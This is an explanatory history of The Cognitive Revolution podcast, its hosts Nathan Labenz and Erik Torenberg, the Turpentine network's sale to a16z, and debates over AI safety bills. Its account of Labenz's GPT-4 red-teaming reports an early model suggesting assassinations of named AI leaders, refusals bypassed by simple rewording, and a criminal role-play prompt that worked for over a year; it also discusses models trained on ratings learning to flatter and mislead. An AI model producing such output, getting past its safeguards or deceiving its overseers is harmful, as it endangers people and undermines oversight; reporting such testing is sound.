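# Nathan Labenz, Erik Torenberg and the Turpentine podcast network

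## How the show began and became part of Turpentine (2023)

The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, and Erik Torenberg, an investor and podcaster, released the first episode on 3 February 2023, according to the podcast directory Podm8, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Early on, the show joined Turpentine, a network of technology and business podcasts that Torenberg built. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) bought the network in April 2025. By November 2026 the show had reached 405 episodes, according to *The Cognitive Revolution*, a directory page on Pod Engine.

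The two men hold different positions on AI. Labenz worries about loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Torenberg works among founders and investors who mostly want companies to build AI quickly. Techno-optimism, a16z's name for its own outlook, is the belief that technology is the main source of human progress. Accelerationism is the narrower and stronger belief that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. Labenz more or less accepts techno-optimism without accelerationism.

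### The two hosts before 2023

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and founded several technology products before settling on Waymark, as Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with its own podcast, told listeners in December 2023. Waymark let people make video advertisements in a web browser. In *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said customers agreed that the tool was as easy as filling in a form but still had no idea what to say in their videos. Improving the interface couldn't fix that, but GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model, might.

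So Labenz, then chief executive, stopped doing nearly everything else for six months. He cancelled board meetings and told the directors they could attend his introductory AI course if they wanted to see him. The new product started to work, but other parts of the company began to have problems, and he gave his job to a longtime colleague who had been running operations and product. That freed him to work on AI full time in 2022.

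Waymark had been paying OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support programme and had become a good source of feedback. In late August 2022, OpenAI offered some customers a preview of an unnamed new model, which turned out to be GPT-4. Labenz dropped his other projects for two months to test it, as he recounts in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a Cognitive Revolution episode from 28 March 2023, two weeks after the model's public launch.

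Language models make things up, and a layman can't easily tell when. Labenz therefore tested the model by re-enacting consultations he had had with a lawyer, a mechanic and a dentist, where he already knew the outcome. In one test he described a blob of white material that an eccentric dentist had stuck behind his tooth. The model replied that this didn't sound like standard practice, and mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light, a detail Labenz had left out and now remembered. It then recommended roughly the removal that a second dentist had performed. He called the model "human-level, but not human-like". He also joined OpenAI's red team, the outside testers who look for ways a model can cause harm, and found that the early version would help with almost anything he asked.

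These anecdotes come from Labenz alone, and he could compare the model only with his own memory. But by early 2023 he had spent months using a system the public had not yet seen, which few podcasters had done.

Before Turpentine, Torenberg worked at Product Hunt, a website where users post and vote on new technology products; On Deck, which organised communities for founders; and the venture firm Village Global. His official biography, a16z's *Erik Torenberg*, lists him as founder of the last two and as an early investor in Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. In *Introducing Erik Torenberg*, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) date his connection with a16z to 2014, when the firm backed Product Hunt. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, adds that he has spoken to Torenberg nearly every day since 2019, well before the show or the network began.

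Torenberg had also been podcasting for about seven years by 2023. He had a discussion show called Moment of Zen, and in the last week of March he launched an interview show, Upstream, with Andreessen as the first guest.

### What they wanted the show to be

The second episode, from 10 February 2023, is the closest the show has to a founding statement. Torenberg asked where the name came from, and Labenz went through the usual comparisons for AI, which were computers, mobile phones and electricity. He thought electricity was the best of them but still too small, and preferred the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People once did physical work with muscles and grain, then learned to do far more of it with machines and coal. He expected them to hand over mental work to AI in the same way, and daily life to change as much as it had then.

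Labenz doubted that AI's inventors could predict its effects on society much better than James Watt could have predicted those of the steam engine. He therefore planned to interview founders and researchers who were working with the newest tools and were, in his phrase, "already living in the future". Each would have a view of how one part of life would change. His example was the founder of Replika, a company that makes virtual friends. No single guest would know what society was going to look like, but Labenz hoped to combine their narrow views into a broader one. He called his own role "AI scout", meaning someone who tries every product and looks at the field from as many sides as possible.

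Torenberg modeled the format on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast he had long listened to. He admired how its hosts explained the news in their field, said why it mattered to outsiders, and staged debates among people who disagreed. The Cognitive Revolution's newsletter likewise promised to present differing opinions and follow them as they changed. The hosts also told Business Insider, in a passage the show reprints on its page, that they wanted builders, researchers and entrepreneurs rather than "people analyzing from the sidelines".

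There is some tension between those two aims. People who build AI products know a great deal about them but also have something to sell, and the strongest critics of a technology are often people who don't build it. The first twenty episodes lean heavily towards builders. The Cognitive Revolution's first episode, *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, featured the founder of an image-generation company, and the heads of Replika, Perplexity and Lindy followed within two months. But Podm8's list for April 2023 also includes a debate over that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and an interview about the pause with the technologist Jaan Tallinn. The second episode, though it talked a lot about builders, also spent a good part of its running time on whether AI might end in catastrophe.

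On 28 March, Labenz told listeners that the show had entered Apple's top 100 technology podcasts after five episodes and had since climbed to number 60. By then it had gone from weekly to twice a week. In December, Wiblin cited a survey of AI developers in which it ranked third among the podcasts they listened to.

### How the network worked

A podcast network is a company that handles advertising sales, production and promotion for a group of shows. A single host with a few thousand listeners has trouble attracting large sponsors and also has to edit the audio. A network can sell sponsors space on many shows at once and spread the cost of producers across them. It can also promote one show to another's listeners through ads or cross-posts, which are episodes of one podcast released again on another's feed.

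In *Introducing Turpentine*, Torenberg presented the company as "decisively pro-tech" media, made by people who work in technology for others who do. The name comes from a remark he attributes to Picasso, that critics talk about form and meaning while artists talk about where to buy cheap turpentine. Torenberg wanted practitioners as hosts and assumed they could spare only a couple of hours a week. They would bring a show, or an idea for one, and the network would handle everything else.

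Torenberg's post *Turpentine's newest VC podcast* says the network launched on 1 June, without giving a year, and reports 1 million downloads across eight shows. The post announced Turpentine VC, a podcast about how venture capital firms run themselves. Product Hunt's *Turpentine VC* (2023) dates that show's launch to 8 August 2023, so the network launched in June 2023 and had reached 1 million downloads about ten weeks later. The download figure is Torenberg's own and covers all eight shows, three of which were already running before the network launched.

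One of those three was The Cognitive Revolution, alongside Moment of Zen and Upstream, so it is a bit misleading to say that the show joined Turpentine. Torenberg wrote at the launch that he had been working on the network for half a year, which means he started in about December 2022, two months before the show's first episode. He most likely had a network in mind when he and Labenz began. The early episode pages can't confirm this because someone edited them afterwards. The second episode's notes on Goodpods name Turpentine as the show's producer, but they also advertise a human-resources podcast from the network's later line-up. The notes on the show's own website include thanks to a producer, Graham Bessellieu, and don't mention Turpentine.

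Advertising was the network's most visible contribution. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Sponsors* page, one company tells customers to mention "Turpentine" to skip its waiting list, and another uses a web link containing the network's name, which suggests deals that covered several shows. AI Podcasting's *Turpentine Ad Operations*, a contractor's account of its own work, describes four or five advertisements in each episode and at least eight episodes a month, or more than thirty slots a month. Turpentine decided where each advertisement went, and the contractor inserted them.

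The same contractor eventually took over all production work after recording, from editing to the website, according to AI Podcasting's *The Cognitive Revolution*. Labenz recalls a first email and a conversation in his testimonial there, so it sounds as though he picked the firm himself. Turpentine hardly had the staff to do all this work. In *Executive summary*, a later business plan, Torenberg counts four full-time employees for 21 shows. A team that size can sell advertisements and keep a schedule, but it would struggle to supervise what each host said.

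The Cognitive Revolution and the rest of the network promoted each other. In its first months, the show re-released conversations from Moment of Zen. On 15 April 2025, Turpentine VC carried one of Labenz's interviews, about a16z's investments in voice AI, according to Ivy.fm. The show's episode notes also promoted Torenberg's other ventures. The notes for *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show* invite listeners to apply to a Turpentine network of more than 400 founders and executives, and those for *From Poetry to Programming* advertise jobs on Torenberg's personal staff, including one for an investment associate.

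That last advertisement fits the business Torenberg had in mind. Turpentine was bootstrapped, growing on its own income without outside investors, so every show had to earn money, as he explained in a 2025 interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg joins Andreessen Horowitz as GP to lead media strategy* (2025). His favourite precedent was Industry Dive, a publisher of trade news that sold for $500 million. A trade publication with only 5,000 readers can charge a lot for advertising if those readers decide what their companies buy, because a single sale may be worth tens of thousands of dollars to the advertiser. Torenberg always meant to go beyond advertising. His launch post describes a media company as a source of both cash and information about people and companies that helps with hiring and investing, so a podcast full of AI founders was valuable to him as an investor too.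 The later plan also included building other products for the audience.

### Who owned the show

Labenz, Torenberg and Turpentine have never published the terms between them, and a listener could not have told from the show who owned it. Labenz might have owned the name, feed and archive, alone or with Torenberg, and used Turpentine as a service, in which case he could have taken the show elsewhere. Or Turpentine might have owned them, and anyone who bought the network would have bought the show with it.

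Public sources don't establish who owns *The Cognitive Revolution*. Its 2024 Apple Podcasts listing names Turpentine as the publisher, while Pod Engine names Labenz and Torenberg, and neither listing proves ownership. Torenberg invited hosts to bring an "existing show" without specifying who would own it afterwards.

The clearest statement is about control of the content and dates from June 2025, after the sale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Labenz said he had plenty of help with production and the business side but was "solely responsible" for the guests, the questions and the commentary. Nothing in the earlier episodes contradicts this. If it is accurate, Labenz decided what the show published, regardless of who held the rights.

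### From two hosts to one

In the second episode, Torenberg interviews Labenz to introduce him to listeners, and also reads the sponsor's message. By 28 March, less than eight weeks after the launch, Labenz was already the regular interviewer. He opened the GPT-4 episode by warning that it was "a bit different" because he was the guest. Torenberg still read the advertisements, and told listeners that he had invested in the sponsor, an advertising company called Omneky.

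By August, the episode descriptions on Metacast's *The Cognitive Revolution* (2023) had settled on the formula "Nathan sits down with" that week's guest. Torenberg returned for special occasions. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Labenz called Torenberg and, in a long episode, told him a part of the GPT-4 story he had been holding back. Introducing an extract from that episode the next month, Wiblin called Labenz the show's host and Torenberg his cohost. Both descriptions were fair, though by then Torenberg mostly listened.

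After the change, Apple's podcast directory still named two hosts in 2024, and Pod Engine's still did in November 2026. The *About* page on The Cognitive Revolution's own website names only Labenz.

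## What the two hosts and their circles said about AI risk (2023 to early 2025)

Labenz set out his worries about AI in the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, on 10 February 2023. He had been reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, since about 2007, and found his arguments extremely compelling and also highly speculative. For years he compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Another probably wouldn't hit us soon, but it would be so bad that some people ought to spend their careers watching the sky. An AI catastrophe likewise seemed unlikely to him, but he thought somebody should be working on it, and he supported those people while running a company.

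By 2023 he was less sure that AI was unlikely to take over the world. He couldn't say whether the chance was 5% or 25%, and he was open to hearing from people who thought it was 1% or 50%. He would still worry at any of those numbers. The people who called the idea silly mostly seemed to be thinking of the Terminator films, which he didn't consider an argument.

The asteroid comparison is a good reason to study AI risk, but it doesn't show that anyone should slow AI down. Watching the sky is cheap and harms nobody, whereas delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Astronomers can also estimate the odds of an impact from past impacts, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. To justify more than study, Labenz needed to explain how a catastrophe might happen.

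### Why human ratings worried him

Yudkowsky originally argued that a small, very capable program would improve itself repeatedly until nobody could stop it. Labenz thought this didn't look much like the AI of 2023, which was broad, useful and not very reliable. He was more worried about how companies were training it.

People score a chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. But people make predictable mistakes. They enjoy flattery, for instance, and sometimes score a pleasant answer above a true one. In those cases, training rewards the model for misleading people, and a model that improves at this is learning what people will fall for. Its developers then have trouble knowing when to believe it, because they test it mostly by reading its answers, and nobody could yet see clearly what was going on inside the model. Labenz described a race between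 the companies making models more powerful and the researchers trying to work out how the models reach their answers.

The early steps of this argument are hard to dispute, but going from flattery to a disaster for humanity is a much bigger leap, and he didn't explain how it would happen. He offered an analogy instead, while warning that he distrusted analogies. On a trip to the Detroit nature centre with his children, he noticed that nature centres everywhere have frogs, lizards, bees and small mammals. Each of these began in one place and spread because it was fit and adaptable, and he thought AI might do the same much faster.

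He also said that, even without deception, people could come to depend on AI so heavily that they forgot how to do things themselves. A large solar storm in the mid-1800s did little harm because there was no electrical grid to damage, but a similar interruption could be terrible for people that dependent on AI.

### Torenberg's question about Peter Thiel

Torenberg then asked about the optimistic case, saying that listeners heard plenty from people who feared AI but not much about what a utopia might look like. He also wanted Labenz to respond to Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder. According to Thiel, the people who set out to build AI ten or fifteen years earlier were idealists who felt a duty to bring it about, but they had since become frightened and passive, and society as a whole had lost its faith in technology in the same way.

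Labenz thought Thiel was broadly right about society. Builders finished the Empire State Building in a little over 400 days, and now a single public toilet in San Francisco might never get past everyone who can veto it. But he didn't want to "rush to apply that to AI", which he considered fundamentally new. He thought many powerful systems were about to arrive at once and that nobody knew how they would interact. He also thought Thiel had the facts about AI wrong. Sam Altman was going pretty fast at OpenAI, and Labenz didn't see how anyone could look at the previous five years and conclude that AI's developers had stopped believing in technology.

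Torenberg tried again, saying that perhaps Altman was the exception, but Facebook and Google had started with a big lead, "and yet what happened?" Labenz agreed that Google had become bureaucratic, but said language models had only just become good enough to threaten its search business, so the company hadn't been slow to respond for very long.

That follow-up was the closest Torenberg came to arguing Thiel's side himself, but it was a question a decent interviewer would have asked whatever his own views. Someone can also believe both that Google was slow and that AI is dangerous.

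### Speeding up some AI and pausing the rest

Labenz's reply to Thiel grew into a general position. By November 2023, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he was calling himself "an adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser". He wanted people to use existing AI much more and companies to hold off on training models a hundred times larger until researchers could show that those models were under control.

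Self-driving cars were Labenz's favourite example of something to speed up. He told Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations* that he liked their narrowness. Engineers build a driving system to do one job, and it won't unexpectedly start doing scientific research. Labenz worried about systems that could do science and pursue long-range goals of any kind, because they might do things their developers had never thought to test.

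He cared more about a model's size, though, than whether its purpose was narrow or general. The application he talked about most was an AI doctor for people who can't get a human one, and he had in mind GPT-4 and similar models, which are about as general as software gets. He told Casado that he had asked Google's medical AI team whether they could build their AI doctor if Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading model, were the best they would ever have. They thought they could, but that it would take a little longer.

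If they were right, the world could get many of AI's benefits without much larger models. It is less clear that such a pause is practical. Revenue from current models helps pay for the next ones, so faster adoption tends to bring faster scaling.

### Torenberg's circle and Torenberg's own words

Marc Andreessen, whom Torenberg spoke to nearly every day, was far less worried. In June 2023 he published an essay of almost 7,000 words arguing that AI does not threaten humanity, and he discussed it with Casado on a16z's podcast, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). That autumn he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Labenz told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he agreed with 80% or even 90% of the manifesto. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for nuclear power, for example. But he hated the manifesto's talk of "the enemy", and he thought such extreme language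 from a leading investor would make governments more likely to regulate AI. He allowed that the language might be a good way to attract very ambitious founders.

Andreessen and Torenberg also belonged to a set of private group chats among people in technology. In their joint announcement of April 2025, Andreessen dates the start of the "group chat era" to 2019 and credits Torenberg with "a valuable role in facilitating the vibe shift". He doesn't explain what shifted or mention AI risk. He was also welcoming Torenberg to his firm as a partner, so this may not be a careful account. The same announcement lists companies in which both men had invested, including Replit, which makes programming tools, and Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles. The two men were therefore friends with shared financial interests well before the sale.

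Torenberg's discussion show, Moment of Zen, aired more than one opinion about AI. In the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz praised a speaker on Moment of Zen for explaining Yudkowsky's view well. Torenberg relayed the view of another guest, Flo Crivello of the AI company Lindy, that AI was overhyped in the short term and underhyped in the medium term. Torenberg's interview show, Upstream, also carried Labenz's account of testing GPT-4, and The Cognitive Revolution's notes list a segment of almost twenty minutes on the most concerning thing about the model. None of this establishes what Torenberg thought about loss of control over AI.

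Torenberg had called Turpentine "decisively pro-tech", which describes an attitude to technology in general. In the second episode he called Labenz's summary of the upside and the downside "well put", but didn't say which he found more likely or give his own odds.

### The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Labenz and Torenberg recorded an episode about the firing four days later, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, while Altman's future was still uncertain.

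Labenz opened with what he called his "accelerationist prayer", in the extract that 80,000 Hours later broadcast. He read out a study in which Waymo's driverless cars had covered 3.8 million miles without causing an injury claim. Human drivers, at 1.11 claims per million miles, would have caused about four. He then cited research in which GPT-4 did better than human respondents on difficult medical images, and said patients should have it straight away. He asked Torenberg whether this had established his credentials with accelerationists. Torenberg said Labenz had "extended the olive branch" and that they would now wait for a response.

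Labenz then told the part of his GPT-4 story that he had kept to himself for a year. He wrote that about thirty people had joined OpenAI's red team and only half of them were doing much. When he pretended to be an anti-AI radical and kept pushing, the first version of the model suggested assassinating AI leaders and gave him names. OpenAI then supplied a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused the most obvious ones, but Labenz could get around the refusals with very simple changes of wording. OpenAI's staff at first told him they couldn't reproduce the problem.

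Labenz didn't think GPT-4 was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and he told OpenAI that he supported its release. He was worried about its successor, but when he asked how the company would control it, the staff said they had a plan but couldn't tell him about it. Friends in AI safety advised him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board. She had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, although he had been testing it for two months. OpenAI then removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders.

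OpenAI later released ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than Labenz had seen, and in July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future systems. Labenz said the company had earned a lot of his trust. But one of his test prompts, in which he told the model to act as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information, kept working for more than a year. He reported it again after each update.

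Labenz suggested that a board member who had to learn about GPT-4 from an outside tester might well have begun to doubt Altman's candour. He didn't think his complaint had caused the firing, and he also blamed the board member for not trying the model. His suggestion is a weak explanation of the firing. Wiblin warned his listeners that basically every party to the dispute denied it was about a specific disagreement over safety. Labenz's account of the red team is better evidence because he was there, but he was still one witness, and he admitted he had gone over the conversation with the board member so often that his memory of it might be a little corrupted.

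He also criticised the board, writing that its members had removed a popular chief executive without explaining why and had turned a good part of the technology industry against AI safety. The episode's notes list Turpentine as the network and Torenberg as an executive producer. Turpentine therefore put its name to criticism of the most prominent AI company and to the question of whether that company should make AI that outperforms humans its only goal.

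### California's SB 1047, May 2024

Six months later the disagreement was about SB 1047, a California bill to make the developers of the largest AI models take precautions against disasters. Labenz discussed it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* with Nathan Calvin, Dean Ball and Steve Newman. Calvin's organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. Ball was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank that is usually sceptical of regulation, and Newman is a software entrepreneur who helped create Google Docs.

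Labenz had read the bill closely and explained its requirements. It mainly concerned models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which he estimated would cost up to half a billion dollars in computing power alone. Before training one, a developer would have to give good technical reasons for believing that it couldn't cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. A developer who couldn't do that would have to protect the model from theft, keep a way of shutting it down, and test it after training. If the tests left it unclear whether the model could cause such harm, the developer could release it only with safeguards. Developers would also have to consider whether someone else could easily modify the model to make it dangerous, a particular problem for Meta and other companies that let anyone download their models.

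Ball's main objection was that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and governments don't have a department of electricity that decides how people may use it. He preferred that each existing agency deal with AI in its own area. He expected doctors, lawyers and other protected professions to turn any central regulator against AI that competed with them. He also thought the threshold rested on little more than a feeling that the next model might be the dangerous one, which people had also said about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

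Calvin replied that the bill didn't create a licensing system and that the new state office would mostly receive paperwork. He agreed that governments should usually regulate the uses of a technology, but said they don't wait for terrorists to use plutonium before monitoring who enriches it. He put the largest AI models in the same small category. Leading developers had already promised to take most of these precautions, and he wanted a law to hold them to those promises when competition became fiercer.

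Ball said that California had things in the wrong order. He argued that scientists should study AI and then agree on safety standards before legislators wrote laws. Labenz said this sounded "almost like the case for a pause" and asked why anyone should keep building bigger models if nobody yet knew what a safe one looked like. Ball answered that he didn't argue for things that weren't going to happen. That is a fair point about politics, but it doesn't answer Labenz's question.

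Labenz was closer to Calvin overall. He said the bill was neither an anti-technology power grab nor a plot to protect big companies. He thought some regulation was inevitable, so he wanted to improve this bill. As a long-standing libertarian, he also shared Ball's fear that a new agency would gradually expand its powers. The same guests returned to discuss the amended bill in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Ball discussed the veto with Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*.

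### The debate with a16z's Martin Casado, June 2024

Andreessen's firm, a16z, also took an interest in the bill. After the state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, Midha and Harris (2024), in *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, warned a16z's listeners that it was only the tip of the iceberg. Three weeks later, on 28 June, Labenz released his debate with Casado, an a16z partner, as The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations* (2024). This was almost ten months before the firm announced that it was buying the network. Torenberg doesn't speak in the episode, although the recorded introduction calls him the cohost.

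Labenz had meant to spend a few minutes on their general outlooks and the rest on policy, but the outlooks took an hour. Casado believed that the world is "heavy-tailed", meaning that most distinct situations are rare. Common queries make up perhaps 90% of all Google searches, for example, but most distinct queries are rare. This makes it easy to overrate a machine. A helpdesk chatbot may answer 90% of requests, but most of those may be for password resets. Self-driving cars had looked nearly finished twenty years earlier, he said, and after almost $100 billion of investment they still couldn't compete with Uber on cost.

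Casado expected language models to go the same way. In his view, people had already done the hard work of turning a messy world into words, and the models were learning patterns in those words. Labenz responded by citing Evo, a model that learned only to predict DNA sequences but could help identify an organism's essential genes. Casado agreed that AI would make discoveries in particular sciences, as computer simulations had for decades. But he didn't believe a model that was good at biology would be good at everything else, and he said no computer could simulate the whole universe.

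Labenz replied that he wasn't simulating the universe either. People, he said, look at their surroundings, think about what they want, and choose a next step. A machine that chose better steps than people do would be powerful enough to need safeguards. Casado said that to act in the physical world, the machine would have to simulate that world. It's hard to see why, since people manage without doing so, and Labenz had the stronger argument here. However, he hadn't shown that such a machine was close, and he said he couldn't prove it would ever arrive.

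Casado wanted governments to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying computer science. He said they had taken this approach with the internet, even after the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, knocked out important computers. He thought anyone who wanted to treat AI differently should first show that it was different. Labenz said that developers train these models instead of engineering them, and often don't know what a model can do even when they release it. Casado, who had spent his career on networks, replied that nobody had understood the internet in advance either.

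Much of the disagreement was about who had the burden of proof. Casado wanted evidence of a new kind of danger before accepting new rules, because he was sure that bad rules would do harm. Waiting for evidence works well if the first evidence is a small accident, but Labenz was worried about cases in which the accident might not be small. Casado also had a financial interest in the answer, since by his account a16z probably had the largest portfolio of AI companies, though investing in them also gave him a close view of what their products could and couldn't do.

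Labenz and Casado agreed on several points. Labenz argued that a company selling an AI that makes phone calls on its own should ensure that the AI refuses plainly criminal requests, and Casado called that "totally fair". Casado had no objection to AI companies adopting safety policies voluntarily. Labenz said it would be a tragedy if regulation did to AI what it had done to nuclear power. They also discussed some one-dollar bets, including one on whether a single company would dominate the market within two years. The debate partly inspired a later episode of The Cognitive Revolution with the journalist Robert Wright, *Understanding AI "Understanding"*.

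## The sale to Andreessen Horowitz and the first test of independence (April to June 2025)

On 21 April 2025, a16z announced that it had bought Turpentine and that Torenberg was joining the firm as a general partner, one of the senior people who choose its investments. Labenz, who had debated one of a16z's partners as an outsider ten months earlier, now had a show on a network the firm owned.

### What a16z bought and why

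Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009 and decided to put much more effort into media and personal networks than venture capital firms usually did. Andreessen and Torenberg recall in the announcement that the founders sometimes called the firm "a media company that monetizes via investing". An ordinary media company earns money from advertisements or subscriptions. At a16z, podcasts and articles attract founders, and the firm invests in some of their companies and profits if those companies grow, so a podcast can be worth making even if it loses money.

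Andreessen praised Turpentine's shows for their expertise in particular professions and industries. The sale also included a private social network for founders, and he said some founders a16z had backed were already giving it "rave reviews". Torenberg would make investments and help run the firm's media and networks.

Torenberg described the plan in more detail the next day, in the interview that TBPN Digest summarises. Shows no longer had to cover their costs, and he wanted the most important conversations in a field such as biotech to happen on an a16z podcast, so that the firm could invest in the companies it found through them. Under that plan, the AI founders who appeared on The Cognitive Revolution were worth more to a16z as possible investments than as a way to attract advertisers. The firm would have had little reason to care what Labenz said about AI safety, unless his comments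 put founders off appearing.

Torenberg wrote in *Joining a16z* that "the shows will continue" and that he would have more resources to support the hosts. He did not say who would control what they published. Neither announcement gives a price, and PrivSource's *Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) Acquires Turpentine* (2025) says the buyer and seller did not disclose the terms, so it is hard to tell how much a16z paid for the shows and how much for Torenberg. One news story was headlined *a16z acqui-hires VC tech podcaster Erik Torenberg, who joins as new partner*. To "acqui-hire" is to buy a company mainly to employ its people. The reporter took Turpentine to be a single podcast about venture capital and wondered whether it would change direction.

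### The conflict of interest

The sale gave Labenz a conflict of interest, whether or not he acted on it. He owed his listeners an honest view of AI companies and AI laws, but his network's new owner, a16z, had invested in many of those companies and employed people to influence those laws. By July 2025 a16z managed $46 billion, more than any other venture capital firm, according to *Andreessen Horowitz* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, says in the firm's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* that it is "active on the political and policy side" and isn't hiding it.

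The firm could have told Labenz to invite its people or drop its critics. Even without instructions, he might have gone easier on it, since few people like to embarrass the company that sells their advertising. That kind of influence is harder to detect because it involves no order and the host himself may not notice it.

The show already had conflicts of interest before the sale. Torenberg, for instance, had invested in one of its sponsors. But a16z also had positions on bills that Labenz was covering.

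Labenz continued to cover AI regulation after the sale. In May, a few weeks later, he interviewed Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. Bores was sponsoring a bill to set minimum safety practices for large AI developers, and a16z opposed rules of that kind. In June, Labenz interviewed Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, who had evidently listened to the Bores episode.

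### Perault's case for little tech

Perault had worked on Facebook's policy team and run a university centre on technology policy before he joined a16z in November 2024. He told Labenz that he would not consider his job well done if no AI laws passed at all, though many people thought he would. He said an a16z fund lasts ten years, so the firm would do badly if AI boomed and then a series of harms made the market collapse a year later.

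Like Casado a year earlier, Perault supported the firm's principle that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He wanted the authorities to prosecute people who use AI to break consumer protection or civil rights laws, and said this would take a lot of work. As a law student he spent a summer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, where lawyers spent most of their time building cases because the violations were rarely obvious. He expected the same with AI, and wanted enforcers to have more money and technical knowledge, as well as new laws where existing ones fell short.

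The principle also suits a16z's startups, which the firm calls little tech. McCune compares five people in a garage with a company that has a thousand people working on compliance. Perault says many of the startups don't have a general counsel. A rule that Google could easily follow could take up much of a small company's time, and if it drove small companies out of the market, the largest ones would have less competition.

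This is a good argument against rules that apply to everyone. It is less convincing against rules that exempt small companies, as the bills Labenz brought up were meant to do.

### Harms that only prevention can address

Labenz's main objection was that developing an AI might be dangerous even before anyone uses it. He compared this to research in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to treat it. They don't intend to release the virus, but laboratories have had leaks. He took no position on whether COVID began with one.

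Perault replied that AI development "is just science. It's math," and that society gives researchers a lot of freedom because research does so much good. Although Labenz had asked about an accident, Perault addressed deliberate misuse, saying it would be wrong, and he assumed illegal, to create a virus and then release it to cause a pandemic.

A few minutes later, Labenz returned to the point, saying that if a laboratory had caused a pandemic that killed more than ten million people, no fine could put that right. Perault asked how many constraints governments had put on biological research since COVID. Labenz said that, as far as he knew, the risky research was still going on, though he would support a ban on creating extremely infectious or lethal viruses. Perault guessed that society tolerated the research because it might also help stop pandemics.

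That is a reason to permit some dangerous research, but it doesn't show that punishment afterwards is enough to control it. Punishment deters people from doing harm, but it can't do much to prevent accidents they didn't expect. Perault's better argument was that restrictions would also delay advances in medicine. How much that matters depends on how likely a disaster is, which the two men never tried to estimate.

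Labenz also worried that if AI improved AI, companies might soon have systems far more powerful than anything they let the public use, and no rule would make them tell anyone. He quoted someone at Anthropic as saying, at the launch of Claude 4, that they wanted Claude to take over all the machine-learning research "so we can all go to the beach". He asked whether Perault would support requiring companies to disclose what their systems could do.

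Perault said many such requirements would probably violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force companies to speak. He was especially doubtful about requiring companies to predict long-term risks. He preferred a short fact sheet for consumers, with details like the date when a model's training data ends, so that people would know not to ask it about last night's basketball game. It might well be useful, but the public wouldn't learn from it about a dangerous system that a company was keeping to itself. Labenz didn't raise this objection and moved on to another subject.

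He was more direct in his introduction to the episode, where he said he was "definitely more concerned than Matt" about secretive research, particularly if companies relied on AI to do it or carried out huge training runs without careful testing along the way. He also objected to companies using new models internally without the safety standards they apply to public releases. He thought all this could cause irreversible harm, "for which prevention is the only really viable solution". The complaint about internal safety standards doesn't come up in the interview, so Perault didn't have to answer it.

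### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act would apply only to the largest developers. Labenz said such bills generally require a company above a certain size to write a safety plan, publish it or send it to a regulator, and then follow it. The company decides what goes into the plan, so it largely sets its own requirements. Labenz thought this left developers plenty of freedom.

He expected such bills to cover perhaps ten companies. Supporters usually mention this to reassure people, but Perault called it "the thing we fear most". He wanted a founder with five or ten engineers to be able to build the most advanced models, and thought a law written for a handful of large companies would help keep the field that small. He also doubted that publishing a safety plan would prevent many accidents. Labenz agreed that it was a fairly weak safeguard, but said the purpose was to avoid "flying blind".

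They disagreed about why there were so few leading developers. Labenz often asks people which companies belong in the top tier, and their lists have never had more than ten names. He attributed this to scaling laws, the pattern in which AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data to train them. Perault accepted that computing power and data were already barriers, but asked why governments should add another.

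One of the bill's tests was whether a developer had spent $100 million on training. Perault had asked a technical colleague at a16z whether this would exempt startups, and the colleague said every model costs that much. Perault also noticed that the bill didn't seem to rule out adding up the costs of several models. A startup that trained four models for $25 million each would then count as a large developer. He thought revenue would be a better test, since a company with large revenues can afford lawyers.

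The point about adding up costs is a useful criticism of the drafting. The claim that every model costs $100 million is second-hand, and it doesn't help Perault much even if true, because a startup that can raise $100 million to train a model can probably afford to write a safety plan. Labenz didn't make this point either. New York went ahead with the law, which Lawfare, a legal publication, now lists among current AI regulations.

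### California's SB 813

Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would instead choose private organisations to certify AI systems, and a company would be immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by its certified systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed this version of the bill that April.

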